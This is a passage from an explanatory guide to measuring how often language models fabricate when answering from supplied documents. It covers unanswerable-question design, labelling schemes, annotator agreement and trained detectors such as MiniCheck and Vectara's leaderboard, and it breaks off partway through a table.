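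Good unanswerable questions are hard to write. When Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of theirs, 7 turned out to be answerable. Texts also commonly lack the information needed for questions meant to be answerable. Joren and colleagues define a text as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply this definition, after it had matched human labels on 93 percent of 115 test cases. It labeled the text insufficient for 55.4 percent of the questions they sampled from Musique, a dataset whose questions are all supposed to be answerable.

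Models still correctly answered between 35 and 62 percent of the questions whose texts didn't contain enough information to answer them. Joren and colleagues think the models answered most of these from memory, but some were yes-or-no questions, which a model can guess correctly half the time, and others had only two or three possible answers. Evaluators should avoid both kinds of question.

It isn't clear whether supplying a text makes models more or less likely to admit ignorance. Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1 percent of questions without a text and 52 percent with one, and they suspect that having a text makes a model overconfident. But when Thakur and colleagues supplied documents, the average rate of admitted ignorance rose from 17.1 to 56.4 percent. The results may differ partly because Joren and colleagues included questions that the text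 did answer, where declining less is an improvement, while Thakur and colleagues counted only unanswerable questions.

A test also needs answerable questions, because otherwise a model could get full marks by declining everything. On SQuAD 2.0, which includes both kinds of question, declining everything scores 48.9. Trust-Align 3B, a small model trained to decline when its documents are insufficient, declined 89.3 percent of Thakur and colleagues' unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7 percent for the model it was based on. But it answered only 43.6 percent of the answerable ones.

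### What a good response looks like

When the text doesn't contain the answer, a good response says only that. Thakur and colleagues distinguish saying that something isn't mentioned from denying that it exists. When asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, Qwen3 32B replied that it was not a recognised item and so gave none. The armour did exist, but the model's documents were too old to mention it. Similarly, a response based on the library notice can faithfully say "The notice doesn't mention a café", but "The library has no café" would be a fabrication.

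When the text contains only part of the answer, the response should give that part. If a member asks for the exact day the library reopens, the best answer is that the notice gives only an expected reopening in early April. Answering only "unknown" would be faithful to the text but less helpful.

When the source text contradicts itself, the response should report both versions. If a second notice extended loans to 20 April, for example, a model shouldn't give one date without mentioning the other. Ming and colleagues tested this with 1,500 questions whose documents supported different answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 models identified the conflict about 89 percent of the time on average, and Microsoft's small Phi-3 models did so about 6 percent of the time.

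The request has to allow these responses. Ming and colleagues told models to answer "unknown" if the information was missing. In the separate test of contradictory documents, they told models to answer "conflict" if there were several answers. *Thomson* (2026), which reports on a model intended partly for legal work, uses these two parts of the benchmark and leaves out the science passages. One-word codes are easy to score but leave no room for a partial answer. A more natural instruction is: "If the notice doesn't fully answer the question, give what it does contain and say what is missing. If it gives conflicting answers, report them all."

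The same instruction should go with every question, including the answerable ones, so that it doesn't reveal which questions are answerable. The instruction may reduce accuracy, though. Adding the "conflict" instruction to ordinary passages lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 90 to 85 percent and GPT-4o's from 85 to 83 percent.

### A small test set from the library notice

Here are three test items based on the notice. Each uses the longer instruction above, preceded by "Answer using only the notice."

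| Source text | Question | Expected answer | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original notice | What is the new due date for loans due during the closure? | 15 April | Any other date |
| Original notice | By what date must members collect reserved books? | The notice doesn't give one | "15 April" |
| Notice with "15 April" changed to "22 April" | What is the new due date for loans due during the closure? | 22 April | "15 April" |

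The second question follows Rajpurkar and colleagues' rules because it is relevant and the notice contains dates that a careless reader might give as the answer. Answering "The library doesn't take reservations" would also be wrong.

The altered date is a fairly easy test. The library is imaginary, so a model has learned no due date that conflicts with 22 April unless the original notice has leaked into its training data. To create a real conflict, the evaluator could add that the library will also close "for New Year's Day on 2 January" and ask for the date of that closure. The expected answer is 2 January, and a remark that New Year's Day is normally 1 January would be welcome.

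A proper test would repeat this with many texts while keeping the question the same. Setiawan asked models the same questions with supportive, degraded, missing and misleading evidence. When the evidence was missing and the prompt invited them to decline, the small models answered at most 3 percent of the time, compared with 41.6 percent when the evidence was misleading. Because the questions were the same, the difference must come mainly from the texts.

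### Contamination and private test sets

A test is contaminated if its material has entered a model's training data. This is likely for any test that has been on the web for years, and newer tests often reuse old ones. For example, Ming and colleagues made their unanswerable passages by taking passages from ten public datasets, including the original SQuAD, and removing the evidence.

Contamination can raise or lower scores. A model that has memorized the answer to an answerable question looks better at reading than it is. If an unanswerable question was adapted from an old dataset, the model may give the original answer from memory and fail. If the model has seen the new test with its answer key, it may have learned to decline that particular question.

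Inventing the facts avoids much of this. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, the study that found fabrication rising with document length, drew on a method that fills a database with made-up people, events and relationships and then generates documents from it. Every answer is known in advance, so a program can score the responses. A new random seed (the number that fixes the generator's random choices) produces a fresh set of documents. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which examines how models treat unreliable sources, also uses plausible but fictional subjects, so any "fact" a model repeats must come from the supplied text. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) released a fictional corpus that anyone can reproduce exactly from a fixed seed. This helps others check the results, but the published corpus can end up in training data like any other text, so later tests need a different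 seed.

Invented facts are too easy in one respect, because the model has no memory that conflicts with the document. Wu and colleagues found that the more probability a model gave its own answer, the less often it followed the document. On the subject with the steepest relationship, each 10-point rise in that probability went with a fall of about 4.5 points in how often the model followed the document. A model that is faithful to documents about an imaginary company may be less faithful to documents about a famous one, so it makes sense to test both.

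The other defence is to keep the test private, as Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark does with some of its questions. This is hard to maintain because testing a model over the internet means sending its developer the questions. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes such as the 7 answerable questions in Rajpurkar and colleagues' sample. A reasonable compromise is to publish the instructions and a sample of the items, keep the rest private, and replace them regularly.

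## Writing the rules for fabrication and labelling by hand

After a model responds to the test requests, someone has to decide which responses contain fabrications. Asking only whether the model made anything up is too vague, because careful people disagree about which inferences to allow. A labelling guide settles these disagreements in advance. OpenAI's 2022 instructions covered fabrication in a few sentences, and researchers have since written much more detailed rules.

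### How much text gets one label

A label can apply to a whole response, a sentence, a claim or a span (a run of words), and the choice can change which model looks better. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had people mark the fabricated spans in nearly 18,000 responses from six models. Llama-2-13B fabricated something in 1,677 of its 2,965 responses and the smaller Llama-2-7B did so in 1,832, so the larger model looks more faithful when responses are counted. It looks less faithful when spans are counted, because the labellers marked 3,799 in its responses and 3,302 in the smaller model's.

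Labelling whole responses is quick, and it can catch errors that no single part contains. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) judged each summary as a whole because two statements can each match the source but mislead when combined. For example, a summary might reverse the order of two events or leave a "he" that now refers to the wrong person.

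Span labels show exactly where the fault is, but labellers have to agree on where it starts and ends. In Niu and colleagues' data, pairs of labellers agreed on 91.8 percent of responses but only 78.8 percent of spans.

Labelling claims avoids the boundary problem, but someone has to write the claims out first, and a careless split can create or hide an error. If a response contains "is expected to reopen in early April" and the split changes this to "reopens in early April", the labeller will judge a claim the model never made. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding fabrications that splits a response into claims before it consults the source text. The split has to preserve negations, quantities, dates and expressions of uncertainty, and each claim has to make sense on its own.

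For most closed-domain tests, claims are the best unit to label. A program can easily derive a label for the whole response from the claim labels, but if annotators only mark the whole response as failed, their label doesn't identify which claims were wrong.

### The main labelling schemes

Maynez and colleagues used the oldest of the main schemes, which divides errors into intrinsic and extrinsic. They told their labellers to ignore the general quality of the summary, and to accept paraphrases and anything they could infer from the article. One article described Sadiq Khan as a candidate for mayor of London, and a summary called him a "former London mayor". This error was intrinsic because the summary misused words and people from the article. An invented first name, "Nigel", was extrinsic. Bang and colleagues, among others, use the two words differently, so a guide should either define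 them or avoid them.

Rashkin and colleagues replaced the question of where an error came from with a test in which the labeller puts "According to the source" in front of the response and decides whether the result is accurate. They call a response that passes "attributable to identified sources". They told labellers to apply the test strictly, so a response fails if it changes even a slight detail or leaves out important context.

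The labeller first reads the response without the source and decides whether it is understandable. This order matters because a reader who has already seen the source tends to fill in gaps without noticing. In a conversation, the labeller judges what a sentence means in context, so "He was 25 years old" might be read as "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released".

There is good evidence that the test measures whether models use the source. When models answered questions without seeing the relevant document, 22 to 25 percent of their understandable answers passed. Similar models that saw it passed 87 to 88 percent of the time.

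On news articles, a program that only copied sentences passed the test 99.4 percent of the time, while the journalists' highlights passed 54.1 percent, presumably because the journalists knew things that weren't in the article. A strict fabrication rule is therefore a poor guide to which summary is better written or more informative.

Niu and colleagues divided fabricated spans into conflicts with the source and "baseless" additions, then divided each group into evident and subtle cases. Their examples show what they had in mind:

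| Type | Source | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Most of 500 injured people travelled to Kathmandu by road | A team airlifted the 500 |
| Subtle conflict | A restaurant is crowded all the time | It is in a crowded area |
| Evident baseless information | A restaurant offers takeaway | It offers takeaway and delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | A recipe says to stir in onions | Stir in cooked onions |

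The line between evident and subtle is hard to apply. In another of their examples of subtle baseless information, a customer's praise for an "amazing happy hour" becomes a happy hour that runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. Those invented times could lead someone to arrive at the wrong time, whereas most cooks would have cooked the onions anyway. An evaluator who wants to know how much harm a fabrication could do needs a separate label for that.

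*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) labels a span "questionable" if some people would call it a hallucination and others wouldn't. A clear hallucination is "benign" if a reader would accept or welcome it because common sense, logic or general knowledge supports it. All other hallucinations are "unwanted".

### "Reopens on 1 April" under different rules

The library notice says the library "is expected to reopen in early April", but response A says it "reopens on 1 April". None of these research teams labelled this example, but their definitions suggest how they would label it.

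| Scheme | Likely label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Intrinsic | It distorts a date that the notice contains |
| Rashkin and colleagues | Not attributable | "According to the notice, the library reopens on 1 April" is inaccurate |
| Niu and colleagues | Subtle baseless information, or subtle conflict | The exact day is an addition, but losing "expected" changes the meaning |
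| Bao and colleagues | Unwanted, or questionable | The notice doesn't support the day, though some readers may find it close enough |
| Yu and colleagues | Baseless | The notice neither supports nor contradicts the day |

The phrase can count as a fault under all five schemes, but the type of fault differs. Differences between studies in rates of "conflict" or "intrinsic error" are therefore likely to come partly from the definitions.

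A guide should also include a ruling on milder versions with only one of the phrase's two faults, such as "is expected to reopen on 1 April" and "reopens in early April". Labellers who all reject response A's wording may well disagree about these.

### Borderline cases

A useful general rule is that a claim may be weaker or vaguer than the source text, but not stronger or more exact. Both milder versions fail this rule, which also settles many, but not all, other cases.

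Labellers should accept a conclusion that follows from the text by ordinary inference. Rashkin and colleagues, for example, accept that George Harrison was 25 when his album came out, because the source gives his date of birth and the month of release. In the library example, labellers should accept "the closure is expected to last about a month", because early April is about a month after 3 March. They should reject "The library will be closed for a month" because it leaves out the uncertainty.

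A harder example gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. A response that gives the total length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes has added them correctly, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures are for the cinema versions. Rashkin and colleagues include this as a case where labellers may reasonably disagree.

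**Common knowledge.** Nobody can read a text without some outside knowledge. Working out that "his album" refers to George Harrison depends on knowing that George is usually a man's name. A workable rule is to allow knowledge needed to understand the source, but not knowledge that adds a new claim. Given a notice that the Elm Street library is closed for repairs, a response can state that members can't visit it during the repairs, because that follows from the closure. Adding that members can use another branch would break the rule, since this would be true of many libraries but isn't in the notice.

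Niu and colleagues' ruling on the cooked onions follows the same principle, although it feels pedantic. A labeller using Bao and colleagues' scheme could call the addition benign, which seems closer to how a cook would see it.

Rounding usually makes a claim vaguer, so it is safe if the wording shows that the number is approximate. For example, "just over nine hours" is a fair description of 558 minutes. "Nine hours" without a qualifier would fail a strict reading of Rashkin and colleagues' rule, but many evaluators will want to allow it. The guide could set a tolerance, with exceptions for figures such as doses, prices and deadlines.

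Some number errors can be mistaken for rounding. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, an illness affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the response gave "100 passengers and 5 crew". The original labellers missed the error, perhaps because both numbers looked familiar from the source.

Hedges like "expected", "may" and "reportedly" are easy to skip over, but removing them can change a claim completely. Yu and colleagues describe a source that discusses whether a fraternity could sue *Rolling Stone* for defamation and notes that the fraternity would have to establish damages. The model wrote that the fraternity "cannot demonstrate actual financial harm". The topic and most of the vocabulary are right, so a labeller who checks only those will miss the error.

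**True additions.** Niu and colleagues labelled outside information as hallucination even if it might be true, but added a tag to spans that might be true. An evaluator who wants to allow true additions can then remove the tagged spans without relabelling everything. The tag covers 13.5 percent of spans overall, ranging from about 8 percent in news summaries to 29 percent in question answering. Labellers tagged what they thought might be true, so removing all the tagged spans would also allow some false additions.

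Which additions count as hallucinations can greatly change a model's rank. In Bao and colleagues' data, 48 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contained unwanted hallucinations, which tied it for the third-lowest rate of ten models. When questionable and benign hallucinations counted too, its rate was 83 percent, the seventh-lowest. In about a fifth of its summaries, the worst hallucination was benign.

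Niu and colleagues applied their rule to all three tasks, although they told models to use only the supplied material when asking for answers and restaurant descriptions, and not when asking for news summaries.

The rule for missing information had a surprisingly large effect on Niu and colleagues' results. Some restaurant records had empty fields, such as whether the restaurant took reservations. Models often treated an empty field as a "no", and the labellers marked this as evident baseless information. These cases made up 209 of GPT-4's 354 fabricated spans in the restaurant descriptions, but only 69 of GPT-3.5's 384. Without them, GPT-4 has 145 fabricated spans and GPT-3.5 has 315, so the gap between the two models grows from 30 spans to 170.

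The ruling is right, but the request included no explanation of what an empty field meant. If a single convention accounts for more than half of a model's errors, the evaluator should report those errors separately.

### Who labelled RAGTruth and FaithBench

Niu and colleagues built RAGTruth from 2,965 inputs: everyday questions with three web passages each, records and reviews of restaurants and nightlife businesses, and news articles. Six models from 2023 responded to each input. The labellers came from a professional supplier, had degrees in English, communications or a related subject, and earned 25 dollars an hour. Each labeller saw the source and all six responses on one page. Two people labelled every response independently, and a third review followed if their labels differed considerably. They found at least one fabricated span in 43.1 percent of responses overall, 68.6 percent of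 the restaurant descriptions and about 30 percent of responses for the other tasks.

FaithBench is smaller and deliberately harder. Bao and colleagues started with summaries from a public leaderboard run by Vectara, where many of them worked. They kept passages for which automatic detectors disagreed about most of the summaries, because they thought obvious cases would waste people's time. Some passages were traps, such as a text that combined facts about two unrelated people in the same profession. The final set has 750 summaries, ten for each of 75 passages. Because the cases are difficult, the hallucination rates would be far too high as estimates for ordinary use.

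Eleven people did the labelling, about half of them graduate students and the rest machine-learning engineers. Most were specialists in hallucination detection. In a pilot on 30 summaries, they still didn't know enough European sports terminology to judge some summaries, and some passages contradicted themselves, so the team removed the affected material. For the main work, a browser tool highlighted the sentences in the passage closest in meaning to whatever the labeller selected, which helps when a model has reworded the passage. At least two people labelled each summary and wrote notes explaining their choices.

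The specialists first labelled alone, then discussed their disagreements. Bao and colleagues encouraged them to keep their original label if they were confident in it. Agreement in the independent round was sometimes as low as 0, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Even specialists, then, reached much of their agreement through discussion.

### Calculating agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of responses that two labellers label the same way. Suppose they judge 100 responses. Each flags 20 as containing a fabrication, including 12 that both flag.

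| | B flags | B doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| A doesn't flag | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 12 + 72 = 84 responses, so raw agreement is 84 percent. If they each flagged 20 responses at random, both would flag a given response with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and neither would with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Chance agreement is therefore 68 percent.

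Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the labellers achieved:

κ = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

So their agreement was halfway between chance and perfect. The 84 percent figure makes it look better than that because, as the table shows, most of the agreement is on the 72 responses that neither person flagged. They agreed on only 12 of the 28 that at least one of them flagged.

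The problem gets worse as fabrications become rarer. Two people who each flag 5 responses in 100 at random will agree on 90.5 percent of them on average, which is higher than the 84 percent above even though their labels are worthless.

A real example comes from Rashkin and colleagues, who used Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that can handle more than two labellers. On one set of conversations, pairs of labellers agreed 93 percent of the time about whether a response was understandable and 88 percent of the time about whether the source supported it. But alpha was only 0.60 for understandability and 0.79 for support. Nearly all the responses were understandable, so it was easy to agree about that, while support varied much more between the models.

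Niu and colleagues published only raw agreement, which was 91.8 percent. If both labellers flagged about 43 percent of responses, matching the final rate, they would agree by chance about 51 percent of the time, and kappa would be roughly 0.83. That is high, and plausible for a dataset with many obvious errors.

FaithBench's agreement figures are lower, as expected, because it selected hard cases. Alpha was 0.749 for the consistent and unwanted labels, and 0.679 when benign was added as a separate category. When the team instead counted benign summaries as consistent and made questionable the third category, alpha fell to 0.582. Labellers will naturally disagree about when to use a label meant for cases on which people disagree. Such a label is more useful for referring a case to somebody else than as a final result.

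Kappa, however, becomes unstable when there are few fabrications. If two people each flag 5 responses in 100 and agree on 3 of them, kappa is 0.58. If they agree on 2, it is 0.37. To measure agreement properly on a very faithful model, an evaluator needs a larger sample or extra responses chosen because they are likely to contain errors. Responses chosen this way should not count towards the model's fabrication rate.

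### What the first labellers missed

High agreement doesn't show that labellers found every error, because they can overlook the same ones, as happened with RAGTruth. For Blue Guardrails' *ragtruth-plus-plus*, usually written RAGTruth++, two people independently reviewed 408 of the original question-answering and summarisation responses. The number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865, or from about one for every five responses to about two per response.

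Yu and colleagues then re-examined 2,675 responses, covering all three tasks, to build a dataset called RAGTruth-Enhance. A language model flagged the 1,546 responses where its labels differed from the original ones. Two of the researchers reviewed each of these and discussed their disagreements. They found 1.68 times as many responses containing a fabrication as the original labellers had, and 3.1 times as many fabricated spans. In 676 of the responses they found a fabrication where the original labellers had marked none.

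They sorted the 3,540 new spans by type:

| Type of missed error | Share of new spans |
|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 38.6% |
| Wrong number or faulty logic | 25.4% |
| Inference stated as fact | 17.5% |
| Prior knowledge replacing the source | 8.1% |
| Other | 10.3% |

Prior knowledge can affect very small details. In one case the source named a plaintiff as "Joe Doe", and the model wrote the more usual "John Doe". A labeller can make the same substitution while reading and miss the error.

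These increases probably come from both oversights and a change in the rules. One of the added spans describes Turkey as "a common route" to Syria, whereas the source called it the easiest place to enter from. A strict labeller should reject this, but one using a looser guide might have deliberately let it pass. Nobody can completely separate the two explanations without the original labellers' reasons.

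The new labels may also contain errors. Yu and colleagues checked only 70 of the responses on which the model and the original labellers agreed, and reported over 98 percent accuracy. The sample is so small that the true error rate among the unreviewed responses could be several percent. Reviewing only what a model flags is also more likely to find errors that models can recognise. This matters because other researchers use these labels to test automatic detectors.

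Double labelling gives a rough estimate of how many fabrications both people missed, by a method biologists use to count animals. In the worked example, B found 12 of the 20 fabrications that A found, or 60 percent. If B also found 60 percent of all the fabrications, and every flag was correct, there were 20 / 0.6 ≈ 33 in total. The two labellers found 28 between them, so both missed about 5. The real number is probably higher, because the method assumes that the two people miss things independently, whereas a lost hedge that gets past one tired reader will probably get past another.

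### Training, double labelling and adjudication

Rashkin and colleagues give the fullest account of how to train labellers. Nine full-time labellers in Hyderabad began with pilots of 50 to 100 items and wrote a reason for every judgement. The researchers used these reasons to find common mistakes and revise the instructions. The labellers then stopped writing reasons but recorded difficult cases, which the researchers decided and added to the guide. The training seems to have helped, since 67 percent of the handful of summary labels in a project lead's first check were correct, and nearly all were correct in later checks.

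The labellers still had more lenient standards than the researchers. Two of the researchers labelled 50 summaries and 50 conversational answers, and individual labellers agreed with them about whether the source supported the text 86 percent of the time for summaries and 78 percent for conversational answers. Many of the disagreements about conversational answers involved names. If a source mentioned only "Mayer" and the response said "John Mayer", the labellers generally accepted that this was the same person, while the researchers did not. Neither view is unreasonable, so the guide should include a rule for such cases.

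Once labellers are trained, at least two should judge each response without seeing the others' labels. The evaluator should calculate kappa from these independent labels, since agreement after a discussion partly reflects how persuasive people are. In the worked example, a third person would then adjudicate 16 responses by reading the source, the response and both labellers' reasons, and applying the guide.

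Studies that skip adjudication need another way to combine labels, and the choice affects the measured fabrication rate. Maynez and colleagues counted a word as hallucinated only if all three labellers marked it. Rashkin and colleagues used the majority view of five labellers. Bao and colleagues gave each summary the most severe label any labeller assigned. In the worked example, requiring both flags gives a fabrication rate of 12 percent, and accepting either gives 28 percent.

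The adjudicator should also check a random sample of responses that both labellers passed, because this is the only way to find problems they both missed. A language model can suggest further responses to check, as in Yu and colleagues' review, but it shouldn't replace the random sample.

Even experienced labellers in Rashkin and colleagues' study needed about 264 seconds per summary, compared with 73 seconds for a conversational answer. At the 25 dollars an hour that Niu and colleagues paid, labelling 1,000 summaries twice would take 146 hours and cost about 3,700 dollars before adjudication. The budget should also allow for repeated work. If the adjudicator decides halfway through that "reopens in early April" is a fabrication, someone has to apply that ruling to the responses already labelled.

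## Detecting fabrication with trained detectors

A trained detector is a classifier, often far smaller than the models it checks, that takes a source text and part of a response and scores how well the source supports that part. It can check thousands of claims for less than a dollar, while having people label 1,000 summaries twice costs thousands of dollars.

### How a detector reaches a verdict

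Many detectors build on a task called entailment, or natural language inference. A classifier receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To look for fabrication, an evaluator uses the source text as the premise and the response as the hypothesis. With the library notice as the premise, "Loans are extended to 20 April" should be classified as a contradiction and the statement about the winter storm as neither. Both count as fabrication, so most detectors use only the entailment score.

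Early attempts barely beat guessing, because the classifiers had learned from pairs of single sentences and evaluators gave them whole articles. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, give an example in which the last of a summary's three sentences has no support in the article. An entailment classifier that received both texts whole gave a 0.91 probability that the article entailed the summary. Their remedy was to split both texts into sentences and score every pair:

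| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The method then takes the highest score in each column, which is the best support that any one source sentence gives to that summary sentence. Here the three values are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. Their average is the score for the summary:

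score = (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67.

Finally, the evaluator flags the summary if its score is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, this summary would pass despite its unsupported sentence, because the two good sentences raise the average. Using the lowest value instead of the average would catch it, but then a single mistaken low score would fail a faithful summary.

A second version of SummaC replaced the highest score with a small trained layer that uses all the scores in a column. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4 percent on six sets of labelled news summaries, compared with 72.1 percent for the simple version and 61.3 percent for a classifier that processed each article as a whole. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful texts that a detector passes and the share of unfaithful texts that it catches. A detector that flags everything therefore scores 50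 percent, however common fabrication is.

### Larger classifiers and manufactured errors

*TRUE* (Honovich and colleagues, 2022) compared 12 automatic measures on 11 datasets covering summaries, dialogue, paraphrase and fact verification. To avoid depending on a threshold, it used the probability that a measure scores a random faithful text above a random unfaithful one, where 50 percent is chance. An entailment classifier with 11 billion parameters averaged 81.5 percent, and the simple version of SummaC averaged 81.4. A slower method, which generates questions from the response and checks whether the source text gives the same answers, averaged 80.7. No other measure in the main comparison exceeded 72.2. Averaging these three methods' scores for each text raised the result to 86.0, so the methods made partly different mistakes.

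Some of the detectors' apparent mistakes were errors in the human labels. Honovich and colleagues read 80 texts on which all three leading methods disagreed with the human label, and judged the label wrong in 35 of them. In a random sample of 100 texts, only 10 had wrong labels, but that is still enough to make a perfect detector lose points on these datasets.

Sentences that contain several facts remained difficult for detectors. One summary of a television interview stated that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The expert had disagreed only about labour. To catch this error, a detector has to check each part of the sentence and combine remarks from different places in the interview.

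In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) created training examples that require a detector to combine information from several sentences. They split a claim into simple facts and, for each fact, had GPT-4 write two sentences that supported it only when taken together. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all the sentences, which served as an example that supported the claim. Leaving out one sentence from a pair produced a nearly identical document that no longer supported the claim. In a second procedure, they removed sentences from real documents.

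Training on about 14,000 such examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset brought MiniCheck, a model with 770 million parameters, to 74.7 percent balanced accuracy. GPT-4 scored 75.3 percent on the same test. Running the test cost 24 cents with MiniCheck and 107 dollars with GPT-4. Splitting sentences into separate claims first, which helps human labellers locate errors, lowered MiniCheck's score to 73.3 percent.

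### The strongest detectors of 2025 and 2026

That test, LLM-AggreFact, has become the usual way to compare detectors. It now combines 11 human-labelled datasets, including RAGTruth, and averages a detector's balanced accuracy across them. The 2025 scores below come from *HalluGuard* (2025). The 2026 scores come from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), which recorded the top five on the public leaderboard in mid-November.

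| System | Kind | Year | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | Trained detector | 2025 | 76.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General model | 2025 | 77.2% |
| MiniCheck-7B | Trained detector | 2025 | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | General model | 2025 | 77.6% |
| d1-ultra | Decision model | 2026 | 78.5% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | Decision model | 2026 | 78.7% |
| Decider v1.2 | Decision model | 2026 | 78.7% |
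| Clef | Decision model | 2026 | 79.0% |
| nimble-v4-max | Decision model | 2026 | 79.5% |

A decision model answers a fixed question, such as whether a document supports a claim, with a probability instead of text. It works like a trained detector but handles many other kinds of question. The best decision model is only about two points ahead of the best system in the 2025 comparison, and that lead is close to the uncertainty in the test. Hobbs and Hinson's own product, GauntletScore, which combines three commercial models, scored 79.5 percent, and they put a 95 percent interval of about two points around that score. The test's labels are also public, so any of these systems may have trained on them.

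A detector with an accuracy near 80 percent can still miss many fabrications. One of the decision models inside GauntletScore, identified only as Reader A, passed 89 percent of supported claims when used alone but caught only 67 percent of unsupported ones.

False alarms matter even more when fabrication is rare. Let r be the true fabrication rate, c the share of fabrications that a detector catches and k the share of supported claims that it passes. Then

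reported rate = c × r + (1 − k) × (1 − r).

In the benchmark's RAGTruth portion, people labelled 1,269 of 16,371 claims (7.8 percent) as unsupported. The first three rows below are Hobbs and Hinson's results on those claims, and the last is calculated with the formula.

| | Reader A alone | GauntletScore |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims passed | 92.7% | 84.9% |
| Unsupported claims caught | 78.9% | 90.8% |
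| Balanced accuracy | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Fabrication rate it would report | 12.8% | 21.0% |

The system with the better balanced accuracy gives the worse estimate, nearly three times the true rate. More than half of the claims that Reader A flagged were false alarms. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to catching fabrications and passing supported claims, but supported claims were about twelve times as common, so a small rise in the false alarm rate greatly inflates the estimate.

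### A worked case: Vectara's leaderboard

Since 2023, Vectara, a company that sells tools for answering questions from documents, has published a ranking of models by how often they fabricate in summaries. The ranking uses Vectara's own Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) and is probably the best-known use of a trained detector.

Each model receives the same articles and the same prompt. The current prompt tells it to summarise using only the passage, without inferring anything or using its own knowledge, to output nothing but the summary, to keep the passage's tone, and never to exceed 20 percent of the original length. If the passage is unusable, the model should reply with a fixed sentence saying that it can't summarise it. HHEM gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. It then calculates two figures:

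fabrication rate = summaries scoring below 0.5 / summaries attempted

answer rate = summaries attempted / all articles.

Suppose a model summarises 7,000 of 7,731 articles and 350 of the summaries score below 0.5. Its fabrication rate is 5 percent and its answer rate is 90.5 percent. Both figures should be reported because a model could lower its fabrication rate by declining to summarise the hard articles. Vectara excludes models with an answer rate below 95 percent from its charts of the best models.

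The HHEM score doesn't cover all of the prompt's requirements. It doesn't check whether a summary keeps to the 20 percent limit, and the prompt's ban on inference is stricter than an entailment test. For example, a summary of the library notice that said the closure should last about a month would break the ban, but an ideal entailment classifier would pass the sentence.

#### The change of articles in late 2025

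The original version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* used about 1,000 short articles, mostly news and encyclopedia text. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports a median length of about 217 words. By August 2025 the leading models had hallucination rates of around 1 percent, too close together for the ranking to mean much.

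In late 2025 Vectara replaced the articles with more than 7,700 new ones of up to 32,000 tokens. They cover ten subjects, including law, medicine and finance, and the company calls about half of them high-complexity. One is a passage from a chip manual on how the voltages at a set of pins determine how a device starts up.

Fabrication rates rose sharply. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3 percent. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and most capable model, had a rate of 13.6 percent and missed the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1, which can all reason at length before answering, were above 10 percent. Rates were higher for complex articles than for simple ones and generally rose with article length.

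Reasoning may make models less faithful, but the ranking can't establish that, because reasoning models differ from small, fast ones in many other ways. One is how freely they reword a text, and detectors tend to reject accurate paraphrases. Length could also matter, as it probably did for InstructGPT, because the 20 percent limit allows a summary of up to 6,400 tokens for the longest articles. Hand-labeling a sample of summaries from Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Pro would help separate these explanations.

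The rise from the old rates to the new ones isn't due only to harder articles either. Vectara also changed the prompt at the same time and switched from the open version of HHEM that Tamber and colleagues describe to its commercial version.

Newer models still had higher rates than some older ones in Vectara's table of 22 October 2026, which Hobbs and Hinson cite. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5 and 19.2 percent, while GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6 percent. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1 percent, compared with 7.0 percent for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

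#### How far to trust the ranking

Vectara has a commercial interest in these figures because it sells HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations. Its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by inviting readers to contact it about both. The articles are also private, so outsiders can't check individual verdicts.

The most useful evidence about HHEM's accuracy comes from a paper written largely by Vectara's own staff. Tamber and colleagues tested detectors and general models on four sets of human-labelled summaries. When each system judged whole summaries, the balanced accuracies were:

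| System | Average of four datasets | FaithBench alone |
|---|---|---|
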